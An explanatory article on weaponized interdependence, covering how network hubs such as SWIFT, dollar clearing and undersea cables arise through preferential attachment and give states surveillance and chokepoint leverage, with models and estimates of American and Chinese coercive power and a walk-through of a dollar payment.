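# Weaponized interdependence: control of network hubs as leverage, for states and for AI systems

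## What turns a network hub into a source of power?

Weaponized interdependence is the use of control over a shared network to coerce or spy on those who depend on it. In May 2018, for example, the United States withdrew from the international agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms even if they had no presence in the United States. European governments protested, but the firms had reason to fear the penalties because they relied on a global financial network in which the United States holds a central place. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the practice in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) and proposed a theory of when a state can engage in it.

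The theory takes its vocabulary from network science. A network consists of nodes, which are actors or places such as banks, ports or computers, and ties, which carry money, goods or information between them. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. If one bank deals with five others, and those five deal only with it, the first bank has degree five and each of the others has degree one. A hub is a node that carries so much of a network's traffic that others cannot easily avoid it.

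A node can be hard to avoid without having many ties. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews the measures that researchers use to capture this. Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others, so a firm with only two ties scores high if it is the one link between two continents. Flow betweenness also includes longer routes. It measures how much of the largest possible flow between each pair of other nodes runs through the node, which comes closer to showing what matters for coercion, whether the others could go around it. All these measures use only the pattern of ties and ignore a node's wealth, size or legal authority, so a high score does not show who, if anyone, can exploit the position.

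### Why unplanned networks become centralized

Farrell and Newman trace the shape of the world economy's main networks to the separate decisions of many businesses, each looking for efficiency or market power, rather than to any plan to build tools of statecraft. They use a result from physics to explain why such decisions produce a few large hubs.

In 1999 the physicists Barabási and Albert reported in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* that the real networks they studied had far more highly connected nodes than the standard mathematical models of the time predicted. Those models linked a fixed set of nodes at random, which produced practically no nodes with very many links. In a sample of 325,729 web pages, the average page had between five and six links, but the share of pages with $k$ links fell only as about $k^{-2.1}$, slowly enough for a few pages to have a very large number.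 A network of 212,250 film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, followed a similar curve.

Barabási and Albert reproduced the pattern with two assumptions. Nodes join the network one after another, and each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many ties, a rule they called preferential attachment. In their model, the probability that a new node's tie goes to node $i$ is $k_i / \sum_j k_j$, the node's degree (its number of ties) divided by the sum of all degrees. A node with twenty ties is ten times as likely to get the next one as a node with two.

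The consequence takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose each newcomer brings $m$ ties. After $t$ steps there are about $mt$ ties in the network, and since every tie has two ends, the degrees add up to $2mt$. A node with $k$ ties then gains on average $m \times k/2mt = k/2t$ new ties per step. Solving for its growth gives

$$k_i(t) = m\sqrt{t/t_i},$$

where $t_i$ is the step at which the node joined. With $m = 5$ and 100,000 steps, a node that joined at step 10 ends up with about 500 ties, one that joined at step 1,000 with about 50, and one that joined halfway through with about 7. If newcomers had instead picked their partners with equal probability, the node from step 10 would have only about 51. Nothing in the model makes the early node better than the late one. It was there first, and its lead grew.

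Both assumptions are necessary. The hubs disappeared when Barabási and Albert removed the preference for well-connected nodes, and when they stopped the network from growing, ties accumulated until every node was connected to every other. The exact curve appeared in their simulations only if the probability of attachment rose in direct proportion to degree. Farrell and Newman need only the weaker claim that degree is very unequal, and they allow that real networks may follow one of several statistical distributions.

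Newcomers to a network don't need to know how many ties each node has in order to favour well-connected ones. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) shows that preferential attachment follows from rules that use only a node's immediate surroundings. Suppose a newcomer picks a node at random, follows one of its ties to a neighbour, and connects there. Well-connected nodes sit at the end of many ties, so the newcomer tends to reach them. A small bank would be following such a rule if it asked some other bank which institution handles its foreign payments and signed up with the same one.

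Economic incentives also favor hubs. One is the network effect, which Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye (2000), in their *Introduction* to a volume on globalization, describe as a product becoming more valuable once many other people use it. Another is economy of scale. Joining $n$ participants directly takes $n(n-1)/2$ ties, while joining them through a hub takes only $n$. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative whose messages tell banks to make cross-border payments, served some 11,000 institutions in 2016; connecting every pair directly would have taken about 60 million lines. Farrell and Newman add a learning effect, where central nodes receive more information than others, which gives everyone else a reason to stay connected to them.

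Once a hub exists, lock-in makes it hard for users to leave. Someone who dislikes Facebook gains little from moving to a more private service unless their friends move too. A rival to an established payment network has the same problem with banks. It needs both a better product and a way to get many banks to switch at roughly the same time. Farrell and Newman accept that these network structures can change over the long run, but they argue that newcomers overwhelmingly reinforce them in the short to medium term.

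The internet is a good test of the argument because it became centralized even though its engineers conceived of it as a network without a centre, whose protocols would route around any blockage. According to figures that Farrell and Newman cite, 97 percent of intercontinental internet traffic travelled through roughly 300 cables, and in 2008 a ship's anchor severed two of them off Egypt, shutting down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Networks with strong hubs are generally fragile in this way. They tolerate the random loss of nodes well, since most nodes matter little, but *Power laws in biological networks* describes them as extremely sensitive to attacks on the hubs.

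Many hubs are under the law of the United States or its allies, partly because of when the networks grew. American and other Western firms led innovation when the most recent wave of globalization began, so the early nodes were often theirs.

### Watching, cutting off, and the two conditions

Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways of using a hub. One is the panopticon effect, the power to learn about others from the traffic passing through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one or a few observers could see what everybody else was doing. A state with access to a hub can find out whom its adversaries pay, what they buy and whom they talk to, and use this knowledge in negotiations or to counter a particular move. It doesn't have to do much of the surveillance itself, because banks and internet companies already keep searchable records for their own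 purposes.

The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or deny others' use of the network. It harms a target by disrupting everything the target did through the hub. A bank cut off from a payment hub, for example, loses the counterparties it reached through that hub, including those in countries that have no dispute with it.

To exploit either effect, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, so that it can tap the cable or give orders to the company. It also needs domestic institutions with the legal powers to use that jurisdiction, and no domestic law or norm that forbids doing so. If several states share jurisdiction over the hubs, they have to act together.

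On Farrell and Newman's account, the second condition helps explain why the United States gained the panopticon effect from the internet but not the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it had unmatched access to the world's internet traffic and made full use of it. Under the PRISM programme, the government could compel American technology companies to produce records about people who were not Americans, and the National Security Agency also copied data in bulk from telecommunications companies and from the points where undersea cables come ashore. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency. But the government had no legal mechanism for making those companies cut other countries off from the internet, and several administrations thought an open network served American interests better. In finance, the Treasury had an office devoted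 to sanctions and long experience of regulating banks, so the United States could achieve both effects, provided its allies agreed.

The European Union, by contrast, hosts SWIFT's headquarters, near Brussels, but it could use this position only when its member states agreed unanimously, because its financial regulation was fragmented and it had no equivalent of the American sanctions office. Its privacy laws also restricted the data that internet providers could collect or store, which made the panopticon effect harder for European governments to exploit.

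Institutions can change much faster than networks, as US policy toward SWIFT did while the hub stayed the same. In *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman, 2026), an interview by the economist Paul Krugman, Farrell recalls that the US Treasury had helped SWIFT resist American requests for its data before September 2001 and then reversed its position.

States are supposed to be wary of one another, so it is not obvious why they joined networks that left them so exposed. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2021) suggests that part of the reason is that American officials long failed to see what their position in finance allowed them to do. Some in the Treasury resisted the first financial sanctions as counterproductive, and the strength of the later ones surprised them. The longer a state at the centre of a network leaves its power unused,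 the safer everyone else feels about connecting. It also helped that private firms and nonprofit bodies built many of these networks, since a cooperative of banks alarms a small country less than a foreign government or a state-owned company would.

Farrell and Newman present their two case studies as a check on whether the theory is plausible, and the contrast between finance and the internet fits what they predict. But two cases are too few to show how often having a hub gets a state what it wants.

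### Britain before 1914

The pattern is older than electronic payments. Britain was the hub of the world's trade, finance and insurance before the First World War. Keohane and Nye report that its net capital outflow averaged 5 percent of gross domestic product over the four decades before 1914, compared with 2 to 3 percent for rich countries at the end of the twentieth century.

Farrell and Newman draw on three historians for the political consequences. Harold James describes how the business passing through the City of London gave British military planners a unique view of where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them, which is the panopticon effect. Nicholas Lambert shows that Britain also had a near monopoly over the communications infrastructure of international trade, and that its officials drew up extensive plans to use it to disrupt adversaries' economies, which is the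 chokepoint effect. Heidi Tworek finds that more than a century ago Germany, facing Britain's tight control of submarine telegraph cables, tried to develop wireless technology so that it would not have to depend on them.

### Market size and one-to-one dependence

States can use economic coercion without controlling a hub, and older theories explained it by other means, such as market size. A country with many rich consumers can tell foreign companies to meet its demands or lose their customers there. This threat works only on companies that want to sell in that market. Control of a hub also gives a state leverage over dealings between two foreign parties, such as trade between a European company and Iran when neither sells anything in the United States.

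The other is dependence between two countries. Its classic treatment is *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), in which the economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had used commerce to gain influence over smaller countries in south-eastern Europe. Hirschman started from the fact that either side can stop trading, but stopping seldom hurts both equally. Suppose a small country sells 40 percent of its exports to a large neighbour, and these goods make up 2 percent of the neighbour's imports. The neighbour can easily find other suppliers, while the small country would face a slump, so the possibility of an interruption gives the neighbour influence. Hirschman called this the influence effect of trade. He also identified a supply effect, which the economist Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, describes as the use of trade to stockpile resources and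 steer purchases toward reliable partners. Eichengreen adds that Hirschman could hardly have included international financial markets, which had fallen into disarray in the 1930s and were inactive when he wrote.

Drezner argues that dependence on a network is harder to escape than the trade dependence Hirschman described. A country that depends on one buyer can look for others, and each one it finds reduces the first buyer's leverage. A bank that wants to leave a payment network needs a substitute that its partners also use, and those partners have little reason to switch.

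Aggregate statistics can miss this. Abeltino and colleagues give the example of a country that used to divide its trade between two partners and now relies on one. Its total trade may look much the same, although the country is much more vulnerable.

### The liberal view

Farrell and Newman argued against a tradition in international relations that sees interdependence mainly as a source of restraint and mutual gain. Keohane and Nye, its best-known representatives, recognized that members of a network are not all equal. In 2000 they described the globalization of the day as centred on America and thought this gave the United States "soft power", the ability to get others to want what it wants. But they saw influence running in both directions and pointed out that other countries filter what reaches them. Chinese students built a replica of the Statue of Liberty in 1989, for example, but China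 did not adopt American political institutions.

Nye put the case against treating the United States as a hub most directly in *US is not the world's hub* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2002). He conceded some truth in the image but gave four reasons to distrust it. First, the shape of a network differs from one field to another, and in trade Europe and Japan offered significant alternatives. Second, vulnerability runs both ways, as the financial contagion of 1997 had shown Americans. Third, the image hides connections that matter greatly to their users. London, Frankfurt and Tokyo sent capital to emerging markets alongside New York, and Paris mattered more to Gabon than Washington did. Fourth, central players gain most when the others have no links among themselves, and cheap communication would fill those gaps over time. On the projections Nye cited, there would be 60 million more internet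 users abroad than in the United States by 2003, and capital and entrepreneurs would follow them.

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law and politics, went further in treating networks as a different kind of politics. In a later essay she contrasts a "chessboard" view of the world, a map of borders and capitals, with a "web" view, which resembles a photograph of the earth's lights at night. Slaughter (2009), in *America's Edge*, expects the best-connected state to lead and to have the most say over which problems the world takes up, but holds that its power is "not the power to impose outcomes". A well-connected actor instead manages and orchestrates. Her examples include the campaign against landmines, which began in 1991 with six organizations, grew to more than 1,100 in some 60 countries, and won a treaty. China, Russia and the United States refused to sign it, so the example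 also shows how little this kind of power can do against a large state that won't cooperate.

Both sides accept that some nodes are far better connected than others, but they disagree about whether this inequality fades and whether it can be used to coerce. Nye expected it to fade, but so far it has not, at least in finance and on the internet. Research that Drezner cites found that the United States became even more central to capital markets after the 2008 financial crisis. Internet use spread around the world, but network effects favoured a small number of American companies at the centre, even as the number of foreign users grew.

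The liberal claim about two-way vulnerability has held up better. Farrell and Newman themselves expect targets to insulate themselves, retaliate or build alternatives. They think America's West European allies are the states most able to do this, because those allies control key nodes or could credibly set up their own. In the 2026 interview, Farrell says he and Newman never considered the arrangement a stable equilibrium unless the state using the hub was extremely careful.

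Keohane and Nye continued to reason about pairs of countries. Their essay *The End of the Long American Century* (2025) measures asymmetry by dividing a partner's exports to the United States by its imports from the United States. The ratio is more than two to one for China and Mexico, and about 1.6 to one for the European Union and 1.2 to one for Canada. They say that such ratios cannot capture an entire economic relationship. The ratios also do not show who controls the payment system used to settle the trade.

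### Markets without a hub

Farrell and Newman accept that some markets have no hub, and their main example is oil. They write that the international oil market is too diversified and liquid to have a single point of control, so a buyer refused by one producer can usually turn to another. The same goes for other commodities that have many suppliers and can be traded without shared infrastructure. Shipping routes are a separate matter, and in a footnote they allow for more complex strategic questions and cite a study of Iran's ability to threaten the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf.

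Drezner finds few successes in using energy and transport networks as leverage, although pipelines might seem well suited to it because they are fixed in place and expensive to replace. He judges the results of Russia's efforts to extract concessions from its neighbours uneven. He attributes this to governments' visible control of such networks, which makes others more cautious about joining them.

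The power a hub gives also depends on the target. A country that takes little part in the international economy leaves fewer traces for others to read, and the better it can supply itself, the less a cutoff would hurt it.

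## How much leverage does a share of a network give?

A state that controls a hub usually has no legal authority over the foreign banks and firms that use it, so it can only make them choose between meeting its demand and losing access. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, models that choice. Their companion paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), estimates how much other countries would lose if the United States or China cut them off.

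### Comply or lose access

Suppose a European bank earns €100 million a year with access to dollar payments and would earn €70 million without it. The United States threatens to cut off that access unless the bank drops its Iranian clients, who bring in €5 million a year. The bank agrees, because complying leaves it with €95 million (its inside option), more than the €70 million it would earn if it refused (its outside option). It would refuse a demand that cost it €40 million a year, because complying would leave it with only €60 million.

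This limit on coercion is the participation constraint: a target complies only if complying costs it less than losing access. Write $V$ for what the target earns with access and no demands, $V^o$ for its outside option, and $C$ for the cost of the demand. The target complies if

$$V - C \ge V^o,$$

so the most that the hub holder (whoever can in practice decide what the hub does) can demand is $V - V^o$, or €30 million in the example.

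$C$ measures only the target's loss, and the demand may be worth much more than that to the hub holder. Clayton and colleagues give the example of the American campaign to stop European firms from buying network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In their model, the equipment becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Each firm that gives it up considers only its own loss, but its decision also makes the equipment less attractive to others, including firms that the United States cannot pressure directly.

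A hub holder can increase its power by making access more valuable or by making the alternatives worse. Network effects do both, so they produce the gains from a shared network and also expose its users to coercion. This gives governments a reason to support a domestic alternative even if it works less well.

All this assumes that the hub holder would carry out its threat. A threat against a single bank is plausible, since excluding it costs the hub holder almost nothing. But cutting off a large country also hurts the hub holder's own firms, which lose customers. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) suggest in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that a state may accept this loss to protect its reputation, because other targets are watching whether it backs down.

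### Joining threats together

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* attributes a dominant state's power to its ability to coordinate threats across several relationships. The argument starts with two suppliers that provide goods or credit to a firm and must trust it to pay later. If the firm cheats them, they can recover only part of the debt. Their other protection is to refuse it future business.

Suppose the firm expects future profits worth €10 million from dealing with both suppliers, or €7 million from dealing with only one. Cheating one supplier would cost the firm €3 million, so each supplier can safely risk up to €3 million on it, for a total of €6 million. If a government arranged that cheating either supplier ended business with both, cheating would cost the firm the full €10 million, and the suppliers could safely risk up to €10 million between them.

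The firm gains from this arrangement because it can buy or borrow more. The government can then demand something worth up to that gain in return. Clayton and colleagues interpret China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of official lending abroad, this way. A borrower that defaults also puts its trade with China at risk, so it can borrow more, and China can ask for political concessions. Clayton and colleagues also prove that a dominant state never does worse by joining all the threats it can. Joining them gains it nothing, however, if both suppliers are already indispensable, because the firm would lose everything if it lost either one.

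A plain threat to cut off supplies can also become stronger when two suppliers join it, but for a different reason. If only one supplier cut off the target, the target might buy from the other instead. How much stronger the joint threat is depends on how damage rises with market share.

### The simplest case

Clayton and colleagues measure power as $\ln V - \ln V^o$. For small losses, this is close to the fraction of its profits that a target would lose by refusing a demand.

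Suppose a firm buys an input from several suppliers, and the hub holder controls a share $s$ of what it spends on that input. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily the firm can switch between suppliers. If $\sigma = 3$, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's relative price reduces the relative quantity bought from it by about 3 percent. In the standard model that the papers use, a unit of the input costs the firm

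$$P = \left(\sum_i a_i\, p_i^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $p_i$ is the price charged by supplier $i$ and $a_i$ reflects how useful its version is. Each supplier's term in the sum is proportional to what the firm spends on it. A cutoff removes a share $s$ of the sum and leaves $1-s$, so the price of the input rises by a factor of $(1-s)^{-1/(\sigma-1)}$. If the input is a fraction $\alpha$ of the firm's costs, and the firm goes on spending that fraction on it, then

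$$\Delta \ln(\text{costs}) = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma-1}\,\bigl[-\ln(1-s)\bigr].$$

For an input that makes up 2 percent of costs ($\alpha = 0.02$), with $\sigma = 3$, this gives the following losses. The last column shows the papers' measure, introduced later, with their value for returns to scale.

| Share controlled, $s$ | Price of the input after a cutoff | Rise in total costs | Loss of profits |
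|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.4 times | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.85 | 2.6 times | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 3.2 times | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| 0.95 | 4.5 times | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.99 | 10 times | 4.6% | 18.4% |

The last few points of market share matter most. Going from 95 to 99 percent adds 1.6 percentage points to the rise in costs, more than the 1.2 points added by going from 50 to 85 percent. If $\sigma$ is 1 or less, the firm needs every supplier to produce anything, and the formula no longer applies.

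Two countries that supply the same input can do more damage by cutting it off together than the sum of their separate cutoffs. Suppose each supplies 45 percent of the input. Losing one raises the firm's costs by 0.6 percent, so two separate cutoffs would add up to 1.2 percent. Losing both at once raises costs by 2.3 percent, because neither can fill in for the other. For inputs in different sectors, such as payments and machinery, the papers' main estimates add the losses. A joint threat is still stronger than either threat alone, because refusing a single demand would then bring both losses.

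### What a small rival changes

A rival that takes a small part of the market can remove a good deal of the hub holder's power. If the hub holder's share falls from 99 to 89 percent, the cost increase it can threaten falls by more than half, from 4.6 to 2.2 percent. If its share falls from 90 to 80 percent, the increase it can threaten falls by about 30 percent, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. The rival itself gains very little leverage. If a target lost access only to the rival's 10 percent, its costs would rise by 0.1 percent.

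Maggiori (2026) applies this to finance in the lecture slides *Geoeconomics*. If China gained 10 percent of the market for international financial services, the effect would be small for the world economy but "vast" for American power. Clayton and colleagues likewise call the power lost when a share falls from 90 to 80 percent "enormous". The simple formula suggests a more modest loss, since 70 percent of the leverage would remain. Clayton and colleagues do estimate a larger drop for Russia, which reduced its use of Western finance, and of foreign finance in general, after 2014.

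The rival also has to be able to grow. Clayton and colleagues hold prices constant, so a firm that loses its main supplier can buy as much as it wants from a small one at the old price. That assumption is reasonable when only one small country is cut off. If a hub holder cut off many countries at once, they would compete for whatever the rival could supply, and its price would rise. A rival with 10 percent of the market offers much less protection if it has no spare capacity.

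### Checking the simple case against the papers' formula

The measure that Clayton and colleagues take to the data allows for home suppliers and counts lost profits instead of higher costs:

$$\text{Power} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\sum_{G}\Omega_G\,\frac{1}{1-\varsigma_G}\,\ln\!\left(1-\Omega_{GR}+\Omega_{GR}\,(1-\omega_G)^{\frac{\varsigma_G-1}{\sigma_G-1}}\right)$$

- $G$ is a sector, either finance or all other goods and services.
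- $\Omega_G$ is the share of the target's spending on inputs that goes to sector $G$.
- $\Omega_{GR}$ is the share of its spending in that sector that goes abroad.
- $\omega_G$ is the share of this foreign spending that the hub holder controls.
- $\sigma_G$ is the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers.
- $\varsigma_G$ is the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign supplies.
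- $\beta$, between 0 and 1, describes returns to scale. When a firm increases all its inputs by 1 percent, its output rises by $\beta$ percent.

The simple case has one input, bought entirely from abroad. Setting $\Omega_{GR} = 1$ leaves only the last term inside the logarithm, and $\varsigma_G$ cancels. With $\Omega_G = \alpha$ and $\omega_G = s$, what remains is

$$\text{Power} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sigma-1}\,\bigl[-\ln(1-s)\bigr].$$

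The two formulas therefore agree, except that the papers' measure multiplies the rise in costs by $\beta/(1-\beta)$. Clayton and colleagues set $\beta = 0.8$, which makes this factor 4. A firm in their model then spends 80 percent of its revenue on inputs and keeps 20 percent as profit, so a 1 percent rise in costs cuts its profits by about 4 percent.

How serious a cutoff sounds depends on the measure. At a share of 95 percent, the same cutoff raises costs by 3.0 percent and reduces profits by 12.0 percent. A simpler formula in the 2025 paper gives an output loss of 2.4 percent.

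### American and Chinese power

Clayton and colleagues apply the formula to trade and production data for 2019. They set $\sigma$ at 6 for goods and non-financial services and at 1.78 for finance, where alternatives are harder to find, and take $\varsigma$ to be half of $\sigma$. They estimate power for each country alone and for a coalition. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, among others. Including the euro area matters for finance because SWIFT, for instance, is in Belgium.

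The table shows some of their estimates of lost profits, in log points (close to percentages when the numbers are small). The part that comes from finance is in brackets.

| Target | United States alone | American coalition | China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 (3.8) | 25.7 (8.2) | 2.9 (0.1) |
| Singapore | 6.2 (2.1) | 34.0 (13.6) | 7.8 (3.1) |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 (4.6) | 37.2 (26.6) | 4.9 (1.1) |
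| Vietnam | 1.4 (0.3) | 12.0 (1.4) | 6.8 (0.1) |
| India | 1.3 (0.4) | 4.9 (1.0) | 1.7 (0.1) |
| China | 0.6 (0.2) | 4.2 (0.6) | – |
| United States | – | – | 1.0 (0.1) |

Clayton and colleagues conclude that American power relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. The conclusion about China is clear, since finance contributes little to its power over almost every country other than Singapore, a financial centre with close ties to China.

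When the United States acts alone, finance accounts for most of its power over only four of the 36 countries listed: Britain, Romania, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. When it acts with its coalition, this is true only of the Emirates. But finance produces a lot of power for its small share of spending. The average country spends about 5 percent of its input budget on finance and buys 17 percent of that abroad, and the American coalition supplies 78 percent of the foreign part. Putting these averages into the formula gives a loss of about 7 log points from finance and 11 from everything else, so finance provides about two-fifths of the coalition's power.

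The United States also depends heavily on its allies. By these estimates, the United States alone has less power over China than China has over it, but with the coalition it has about four times as much.

These are losses of profits, which make up only about a fifth of national income in the model, so the coalition's power over Mexico would be somewhat less than 5 percent of Mexican income. The estimates also leave out indirect exposure, such as the Chinese parts in goods that Vietnam sells to the United States, and the sectors are too broad to show narrow inputs such as rare earths, where China's share is much higher. Clayton and colleagues also suspect that the data miss some of Russia's payments through China.

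### How far to trust the numbers

The elasticities are the weakest part of the calculation, because economists disagree about their values and the results for finance are extremely sensitive to them. With the average spending shares above, and $\varsigma$ still half of $\sigma$, raising $\sigma$ for finance from 1.78 to 3 reduces the coalition's financial power from about 7 log points to about 2. Lowering $\sigma$ to 1.2, the bottom of the range that Clayton and colleagues consider, raises that power to 73 log points, a loss of about half of all profits. Power climbs steeply near full control at all of these values, but the estimated size of American financial power depends on which one is used.

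The estimates are also limited to the medium run, in which a firm has fully rearranged its purchases but its country has not had time to build, say, a new financial system. In the first weeks or months after a cutoff, the firm may be unable to rearrange anything.

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) compares the long-run and short-run losses from a disruption to integrated circuits, a world market worth about $500 billion. In the long run, a 5 percent fall in the industry's productivity makes chips about 5 percent more expensive, which costs the world about $25 billion. In the short run, a 5 percent shortage of chips can stop production of 5 percent of all the goods that contain chips or need them at some stage, because a car that lacks even one cheap chip cannot leave the factory. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss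 is about $250 billion, ten times the long-run figure.

The tenfold figure is an upper bound. The loss is smaller if some manufacturers have other suppliers or use a different design, and it shrinks as prices adjust and the remaining chips go to their most valuable uses. But studies of real disruptions also find total losses larger than the direct damage. Damage in the region hit by Japan's 2011 earthquake reduced national growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, while research that Elliott and Jackson cite puts the total loss at 0.47 points.

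Elliott and Jackson argue that putting a lower $\sigma$ into the formula does not capture the short run, because the formula still describes an economy in which prices have adjusted and everyone has found the best available use for what is left. Right after a cutoff, contracts hold prices fixed, workers stand idle and scarce parts sit in the wrong factories.

A threat of a short, sudden cutoff can therefore be much stronger than the estimates suggest. How much stronger depends on the target's stocks and how long the hub holder is willing to maintain the cutoff. The threat weakens after the first months if the target can survive them.

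### When a large share is a chokepoint

Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations reaches similar conclusions from the practice of sanctions. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) sets three tests for a true chokepoint. One country, or a group of close allies, must have a dominant share of the market. Substitutes must be unavailable in the short term. The country or group must also be able to do much more harm to the target than to itself.

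Fishman looks for a market share close to a monopoly. The dollar is used in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. But the United States buys only about 13 percent of the world's imports, so a country shut out of the American market could still sell elsewhere. Brazil and China both set records for total exports in 2025 despite American tariffs.

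These shares cannot go straight into the formula, because every foreign exchange trade involves two currencies and a bank outside the United States can sell dollars. The formula requires the share of a country's foreign financial services that the hub holder could withdraw. For the United States alone, Clayton and colleagues put this at 22 percent for the average country, but their category of finance is broad, and the share in payments is probably much higher.

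A dominant share of a market gives little lasting leverage if buyers can quickly find substitutes. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and shortages followed when China restricted exports. But masks are easy to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Rare earths are harder to replace because a mine typically takes nine years to start production.

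The formula leaves out the harm a hub holder does to itself, which Fishman's third test covers. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and could not quickly sell them elsewhere. But American refineries and power grids need Canadian energy, and the US government exempted most Canadian goods from the 25 percent tariff it announced in 2025. By December the effective rate was 3.1 percent. Elliott and Jackson account for this self-harm in their own measure of power, which divides the damage to the target by the damage to the country causing it.

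Rare earths pass all three tests by a wide margin. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30 percent of the supply of a single rare earth, neodymium, would reduce American output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. With $\sigma = 3$, the simple formula gives a loss of only about $8 billion, even if the United States bought all $3.4 billion of China's exports and China controlled 99 percent of the supply. Much of the difference comes from what each calculation assumes about substitution. The loss would move toward the lower figure if American manufacturers could find other magnets or redesign their products, so China's leverage depends on how long that would take.

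## How have SWIFT and dollar clearing been used to watch countries and cut them off?

When a bank makes a payment abroad, one system carries the instructions and another moves the money. The instructions usually travel through SWIFT, which is based in Belgium and must follow EU law. If the payment is in dollars, the money usually moves between banks in the United States, under American law. The European Union and the United States therefore have different powers over the same payment.

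### One dollar payment from start to finish

Suppose a Turkish company owes an Indian supplier $1 million. Neither company is American, but the payment will almost certainly pass through the United States. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023) explain in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* that few central banks let a foreign bank use their payment systems unless it has a presence in the country. A foreign bank instead keeps an account with a correspondent bank, which makes payments for it in the local currency. In this example, the two companies' banks both have such accounts in New York.

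1. The Turkish company instructs its bank in Istanbul, which deducts the money from the company's account.
2. The Istanbul bank sends a SWIFT message to its correspondent in New York, with the names of the payer and the payee, the amount and the date. No money has moved between banks yet.
3. The New York correspondent checks the names against US sanctions lists and deducts $1 million from the Istanbul bank's account.
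4. It pays the Indian bank's correspondent, also in New York, through one of two settlement systems, Fedwire or CHIPS. If both foreign banks use the same correspondent, it simply changes two entries in its own books.
5. The second correspondent adds $1 million to the Indian bank's account and sends it a SWIFT message.
6. The Indian bank credits the supplier.

Fedwire belongs to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It settles each payment separately and in full by moving money from one bank's account at the Federal Reserve to another's. CHIPS is a private system that offsets payments against one another. If bank A owes bank B $27 million and B owes A $25 million, a transfer of $2 million settles $52 million of payments, or $26 for every dollar. CHIPS achieved about that ratio in 2025, according to *CHIPS*, a description by The Clearing House, which runs the system. CHIPS has only 43 direct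 participants, which settle more than $2 trillion a day. Other banks can use it through a participating correspondent bank.

SWIFT never holds the money, but its messages form a detailed record of where the money goes. In 2017 the operators of Fedwire and CHIPS adopted common practices for tracking payments from end to end through a SWIFT service, according to Swift (2017). SWIFT carried an average of 37.7 million messages a day in 2020. At the end of that year the dollar accounted for 39 percent of the value of payments sent over the network and the euro for 37 percent, but in trade finance the dollar's share was 86 percent.

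Governments can intervene at several points along the way:

| Where the measure applies | What it does | Whose law it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The payer's or payee's own bank (steps 1 and 6) | Freezes a customer's account | The country where the bank operates |
| SWIFT (steps 2 and 5) | Ends a bank's access to the message network | Belgium or the EU |
| Correspondent banks, CHIPS and Fedwire (steps 3 to 5) | Stops a single payment, or closes a foreign bank's dollar account | The United States |
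| A securities depository, which records who owns bonds and shares | Stops an owner from selling securities or collecting the proceeds | The country where the depository operates |

An American bank can stop a payment by rejecting it, which returns the money to the sender, or by blocking it, which means accepting the money and freezing it until the Treasury's sanctions office takes further action. If the Indian supplier had been on the US blocking list, the Turkish company's $1 million would have been frozen in New York.

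A bank that loses only SWIFT still has its accounts and the money in them. It can send instructions by encrypted email or another channel, but this is slow and expensive, and works only if the receiving bank is willing to act on them. If the bank instead loses only its correspondents, it can still send messages, but no bank in New York will pay out dollars for it.

### Reading the messages

In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a jointly owned cooperative to avoid depending on an American competitor. In the early 1970s Citibank was developing its own messaging system and pressing its correspondent banks to adopt it, and European banks feared an American-led monopoly over financial information.

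In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused. As Farrell and Newman recount, it argued that it carried communications, much like a telephone operator, and that the authorities should ask the banks that had made the payments. Lenny Schrank, a former head of SWIFT, later recalled that this was when its managers first realized governments might want the data, though nobody was thinking about terrorism at the time.

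SWIFT held to this position through the 1990s but gave it up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That October, the US Treasury started a secret programme to trace terrorists' money and subpoenaed SWIFT's data. SWIFT could hardly refuse, because it kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The subpoenas could therefore reach even a German bank's message to a Turkish bank about a payment in euros. The Treasury did not need the consent of any European government, and most did not know about the programme.

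At first the subpoenas covered every message from a given period, but later ones specified dates and countries. Cipriani and colleagues cite American officials who said that in 2007 and 2008 analysts searched less than 1 percent of the messages the Treasury had obtained. The Treasury still held the rest, including records about people not suspected of anything.

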